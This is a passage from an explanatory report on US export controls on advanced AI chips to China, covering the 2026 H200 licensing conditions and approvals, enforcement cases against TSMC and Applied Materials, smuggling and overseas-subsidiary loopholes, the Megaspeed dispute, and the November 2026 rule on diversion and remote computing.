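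Albergotti contrasted this with the testimony of Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, to a Senate subcommittee. Allen argued that without the controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. He quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. Liang's complaint is important evidence because DeepSeek is the usual example of the controls' failure. A company can build an excellent model with limited computing power and still be held back by the limit.

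BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 13 January 2026. It would now review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, where it had previously presumed denial. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, set out the conditions:

- the sales must not materially delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers;
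- total shipments to China must not exceed half of equivalent shipments to users in the United States;
- the seller must identify the final users, including anyone who will use the chips remotely, and restrict resale;
- the chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

The government meant to use the last condition to collect its 25 per cent. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a chip shipped directly from there to China would not enter the United States. Routing it through the United States makes it an American import, on which Washington can charge a tariff. The tariff formally avoids the ban on export taxes, although the chips enter the country only because BIS requires them to.

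Tang and Tran doubted that anyone could enforce the conditions on users. Once a chip is in China, the buyer can pass it on, a shell company can hide who owns it, and American inspectors have little power to check. They also cited researchers who estimated that the volume limit would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips China was expected to make that year. They thought Beijing would probably treat the H200 as a stopgap while its own industry grew. Reports already suggested that China was making some companies buy domestic chips in order to import foreign ones.

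### How BIS handled the applications

In the summer of 2025, The Wire China's sources said that licence approvals had almost stopped. Outsiders had few ways to check this because BIS had not published its usual annual report on trade with China since 2022. In August 2025 the Senate passed a bill requiring the bureau to give Congress details of its licensing every year.

The H200 applications seem to have received more attention. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressured staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. But Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said the review took more than half a year and the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Both accounts may be true, since Kessler could have hurried the end of a long review.

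The best evidence came from BIS's licensing records for Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November 2026 under a provision that allows disclosure when secrecy would harm the national interest. The committee called it the most detailed disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X.

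Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), an unbylined story, listed four of the buyers. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, which together make up 31 per cent of the approved chips. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, noted that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. Tencent was added before its licence was cleared. Freifeld reported in January 2025 that the Pentagon was adding the company, a decision Tencent called a mistake.

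Chris McGuire, a former US official, said the approvals raised doubts about whether Commerce had "conducted any serious national security review". According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said two firms named in Nvidia's applications were suspected fronts for smuggling, though he did not know whether BIS had approved sales to them. BIS replied that several government agencies take part in its decisions and that Congress had also received information on denials.

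Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, was less troubled. He told CNBC that BIS had approved about one chip in four and did not seem to be approving everything "willy nilly". But that ratio may partly reflect the volume limit rather than careful screening. If the estimate that Tang and Tran cited was about right, the limit would have capped sales at around a million H200s however many chips the companies requested, and BIS approved nearly that many in six months.

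### Where sales stand

The records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" as of 11 May 2026, according to Inquisitr, and the committee's figures do not show how many arrived later. McGuire spoke of chips "sent" to military-linked companies, but his figure of over 30 per cent matches those companies' share of the approvals.

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November 2026 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another story without a named reporter, noted that she gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

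Beijing's restrictions are the most likely explanation. Reuters had reported earlier that month that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because China would not approve large-scale imports, though several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Morrison Foerster notes that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Beijing rather than Washington was keeping these chips from the mainland.

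The estimate of 600,000 chips in storage is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's results. If Nvidia had sold them all in its latest quarter, $2.4 billion would come to $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Buyers may have paid for most of the chips in an earlier quarter or may not have paid yet, or the estimate may be too high. Nvidia refers only to "limited shipments".

The company has not given up on the Chinese market. Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive in November and returned later that month, was still defending chip sales to China on the eve of his 3 December Senate testimony, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

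## How restricted chips reach China and how the rules are enforced

BIS's licensing records cover only sales for which companies requested permission, but Chinese buyers have also obtained restricted technology without a licence. A foreign factory can make the chip, a toolmaker can send its machines through another country, or a smuggler can re-export a server that was sold lawfully elsewhere. A Chinese company can also order through a subsidiary abroad or rent computing power from a foreign data centre. Some of these routes were plainly illegal, while others were legal, or arguably legal, until BIS changed or clarified its rules.

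### The TSMC chip in Huawei's processor

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when the expanded foreign direct product rule cut Huawei off. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, then regarded as the most advanced AI chip mass-produced by any Chinese company, and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) made by TSMC. According to Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*, which credits Reuters and Bloomberg, TSMC had alerted the Commerce Department after receiving a suspicious order for something resembling the Huawei processor.

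The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Freifeld and Potkin reported in *US ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China*, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the Commerce Department had sent TSMC a letter in November restricting a whole category of chips for Chinese customers. The letter covered AI accelerators and graphics processors with 7-nanometre or more advanced designs, according to the copy of the story in The Korea Times (2024), and took effect the following Monday.

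BIS followed in January 2025 with an industry-wide rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set out extra customer checks for chip factories and the companies that package and test chips. A factory must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip, unless the US government trusts the designer or the factory can rebut the presumption in another permitted way. In the same month, the Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List.

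In April 2025, Freifeld (2025) reported in *TSMC could face US$1 billion or more fine from US probe* that the company could be fined $1 billion or more over the affair. Her two sources based the figure on rules that allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, told her that TSMC had made nearly three million chips to the Sophgo design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. A maximum fine of $1 billion would imply sales of $500 million, or about $170 a chip on Heim's count. The maximum fine therefore depends on what TSMC charged for the silicon, which is far less than the finished AI processors are worth to Huawei.

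The main dispute is over how much TSMC should have known. A contract chipmaker works from its customer's designs and often can't see what product a chip ends up in. TSMC said in its annual report that month that, despite its best efforts, there was "no assurance" that investigators would find no compliance problems, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Heim argued that the design was visibly for AI, and that this alone should have stopped TSMC from making it for a company headquartered in China, whether or not TSMC could trace the chip to Huawei.

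Freifeld wrote in April 2025 that the government had taken no public action against TSMC. The $1 billion penalty in her headline was only what two people thought possible. BIS normally sends a company a "proposed charging letter" listing the dates and value of the alleged violations, and the company has 30 days to respond. Neither the government nor TSMC has announced a settlement since Freifeld's report. There is also indirect evidence that BIS had not fined TSMC $1 billion by February 2026, because it then described a $252 million penalty against another company as its second-highest ever. (That ranking must leave out ZTE's $1 billion penalty, since the disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023.)

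The case also affected buyers of Huawei's chips. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI diffusion rule, BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been produced in breach of US controls. Export law forbids people to deal in goods they know to be the product of a violation, so a company that used the chips without permission could also be breaking the law. BIS first announced that using them "anywhere in the world" violated the controls, then removed those words but left the guidance itself unchanged. Beijing protested. The legal risk gave data-centre operators in Southeast Asia and the Gulf a reason to avoid Huawei's chips, whatever their price.

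### Chipmaking machines by way of South Korea

The Commerce Department put Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, on the Entity List in December 2020 over apparent ties to the Chinese military, which SMIC denied. Freifeld (2023) reported in *Applied Materials under US criminal probe for shipments to China's SMIC* that the Justice Department was investigating Applied Materials, the largest American maker of chipmaking equipment. Three people told her that the company had repeatedly shipped equipment from its plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts, to a subsidiary in South Korea, which sent it on to SMIC without export licences. In October 2022, the company had disclosed a subpoena about "certain China customer shipments" but gave no details. Its shares fell 7.3 per cent after her story and its quarterly results came out.

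The case ended on 11 February 2026 with a civil settlement. Freifeld and Ward (2026), in *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China*, reported that the company and its Korean subsidiary had made 56 illegal shipments of ion implanters in 2021 and 2022. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

Applied Materials partly built the machines in the United States and finished and tested them in South Korea, an arrangement it called "dual-build". It argued that the Korean work was a "substantial transformation", a test customs officers use to decide where a product comes from, and that the finished machines might therefore be Korean and fall outside American jurisdiction. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) explains why BIS rejected this argument. Production began in the United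 States, almost all the parts came from there, and further assembly abroad did not make the machines foreign. BIS regards substantial transformation as a customs doctrine with no place in export control, so the argument will not protect other toolmakers with Asian assembly plants.

The settlement confirms Freifeld's account of the route, the supplier, the customer and the dates. BIS valued the illegal shipments at $126 million, less than the "hundreds of millions of dollars" one of her sources had given for the equipment. Her 2023 headline mentioned a criminal investigation, though she wrote that it was unclear whether charges would follow. Applied Materials later said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their inquiries without action.

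BIS (2026) announced that Applied Materials' penalty was twice the value of the shipments, the most the law allows. Seagate's $300 million penalty was larger, but it was little more than a quarter of the value of the disk drives Seagate had shipped to Huawei, which was $1.1 billion. Applied Materials also agreed to audits of its compliance programme and accepted a three-year export ban, which is suspended as long as the company keeps its commitments. It no longer employs the compliance staff and senior trade executives responsible for the shipments.

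A fine imposed years after a sale does not recover the machines, but BIS can act sooner by cutting off supplies to a particular plant. It did so after August 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced chip that SMIC had made despite the controls. Reuters reported in February 2024 that the Commerce Department had sent dozens of letters to SMIC's American suppliers, suspending permission to sell to its most advanced factory. Those sales had continued until then, even though SMIC was on the Entity List, because BIS had licensed them.

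### Smuggling through third countries

Smuggling usually begins with a lawful sale. A company in a country that can buy AI chips freely orders servers, names itself as the user, and then ships them to China or sells them to someone who will. The company looks like an ordinary customer to the manufacturer. American investigators can inspect the company's premises only if the local government cooperates, and the servers may be gone by the time they do.

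DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made chip smuggling an urgent question in Washington. At the end of that month, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was looking into whether the company had used chips that could not legally go to China. A source said organised smuggling had been traced to places including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The inquiry did not establish that DeepSeek had relied on smuggled chips. DeepSeek could have trained its best-known models on the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia had sold legally in China.

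The scale of smuggling is hard to measure because only failed attempts come to light. Under the second Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). These are allegations, but they have changed the mind of Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang. He testified to the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

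The departments also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties over the Biden administration but did not explain how they calculated it. It cannot be a simple comparison of totals, because 18 times Seagate's fine alone is $5.4 billion, more than 20 times what Applied Materials paid.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can have them delivered to its own data centre in Malaysia. As Freifeld's earlier reporting had indicated, the October 2023 rules required a licence for advanced chips going to any company headquartered in China, wherever it took delivery.

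The Entity List had a similar gap until 29 September 2025, when BIS extended the restrictions to any business at least half owned by listed companies. Beijing objected strongly, and after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce that autumn, BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November. Subsidiaries were again restricted only if the list named them. This was another security control that Washington gave up, at least temporarily, in a trade negotiation.

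Meanwhile, the older rule on chips had become uncertain. On Sunday 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department posted guidance saying it would enforce the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. The same day, Freifeld and Potkin reported that an unsigned paper about a loophole, dated the previous Friday, had been circulating in Washington. It warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened". They reported that the Trump administration had created the loophole a year earlier, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, which governed licences for AI chips worldwide.

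One anonymous source in the chip industry estimated that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips were shipped that year, though the reporters wrote that the true number was unclear. If the estimate is right, the total may have approached the 879,868 chips that BIS later licensed for China itself, and the unlicensed chips could have included Nvidia's much more powerful Blackwells. Chris McGuire, the former official who later criticised the H200 approvals, thought that Chinese companies had "very likely" been buying at scale.

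Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because a letter from the Commerce Department already barred it from shipping to such customers. That is hard to reconcile with a large flow of Blackwell chips, unless the chips went through other companies. The letter bound only Nvidia, so a server maker that had bought its chips could have believed it was free to resell them. Freifeld and Potkin's story doesn't establish whether this happened.

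BIS denied there had been any gap. A spokesperson said the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023", which would mean any such sales had been illegal all along. The law firm Morrison Foerster was less sure, describing a "lack of clarity" after May 2025 about which parts of the abandoned rule still applied, including parts that had put older BIS guidance into law. The answer determines whether companies that sold chips in those twelve months used a loophole or owe penalties.

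Under the guidance, data centres that already had the chips could keep using them, and suppliers could keep servicing the equipment. McGuire also pointed to a second loophole, saying that TSMC and other factories no longer had to make extra checks for Chinese front companies. BIS had introduced that requirement after TechInsights found TSMC's silicon in a Huawei processor.

### The dispute over Megaspeed

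Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that was a large Nvidia customer, has been accused of diverting American chips to China, which it denies. The main disclosures about it came from outlets other than Reuters. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that American officials were investigating the company, and a year later Axios reported a dispute over it inside the Trump administration. Nvidia also denies wrongdoing. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

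The quarrel was over adding Megaspeed to the Entity List. Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, reported for Axios that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC that his department, the State and War departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list "for months, but Commerce has the pen". Under the export regulations, a committee from several departments decides on new entries by majority vote, but Commerce chairs it and BIS publishes the result. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was already being criticised for inaction, and the criticism grew sharper after Huang admitted to an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom the government suspects of being a Chinese intelligence asset.

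Three days after Bessent's interview, the Commerce and Justice departments responded with their account of the investigation, which Commerce had opened in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

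The chronology rebuts the charge that Commerce did nothing, but it does not contradict Bessent. The departments did not explain why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. Nvidia had decided to stop selling to Megaspeed, but a listing would have bound Nvidia's competitors too. Waiting can be justified when a listing would alert a suspect to an investigation. But investigators had already questioned Megaspeed's chief executive in person by June 2025, so secrecy does little to explain the wait over the following 17 months.

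The friction showed again in the announcement of the November 2026 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security released it two days after Bessent spoke and, unusually, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The bureau gave no reason in the announcement for naming them. Commerce may have been sharing the credit, telling companies that disliked the rule whom to blame, or making clear that Bessent's department had now done the drafting.

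### The November 2026 rule

The rule covers both diversion and renting. To prevent diversion, it requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers riskier than normal. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

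Singapore's government replied on 16 November that the country was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies that used their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws. The government was discussing the details with American officials, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026).

The exemption for buyers with an American headquarters or parent company resembles the gatekeeper role for big American cloud companies that Alper and Freifeld had found in the draft diffusion rule. A Malaysian data-centre company must now wait for a licence that a nearby American competitor does not need.

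Renting chips is harder to control because no hardware crosses a border. A Chinese developer can train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia, and for years the controls on shipments did not cover this. The new restriction on overseas data centres applies if the seller knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese or other covered customers. BIS will consider licence applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must get the licence.

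Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, added up over all the chips those customers can access. An H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them would exceed it. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which score about the same and would total roughly 32 million. A training run of that size would therefore exceed the limit, but smaller businesses could stay under it.

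Operators cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work between buildings, because it counts data centres together if they are networked to function as a whole. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would be of little use for training a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data, but it could work for running a trained model, because separate groups of chips can answer separate users.

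BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, saying they do not pose the same threat. The exemption is valuable to China's internet companies but hard to police. The same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model, and the data centre's operator would have to know which the customer was doing.

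The rule also tightens controls on manufacturing, where the Sophgo case had exposed a weakness. It gives factories and packaging companies fewer ways to rebut the presumption that an advanced chip is restricted when its designer, or the designer's parent company, is in certain countries. This partly addresses McGuire's complaint from the previous May.

Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect on 19 November have a conditional 30-day allowance. Data centres that were already above the computing limit for Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster warns that BIS made "contestable assertions" about whether some of those older arrangements had been legal.
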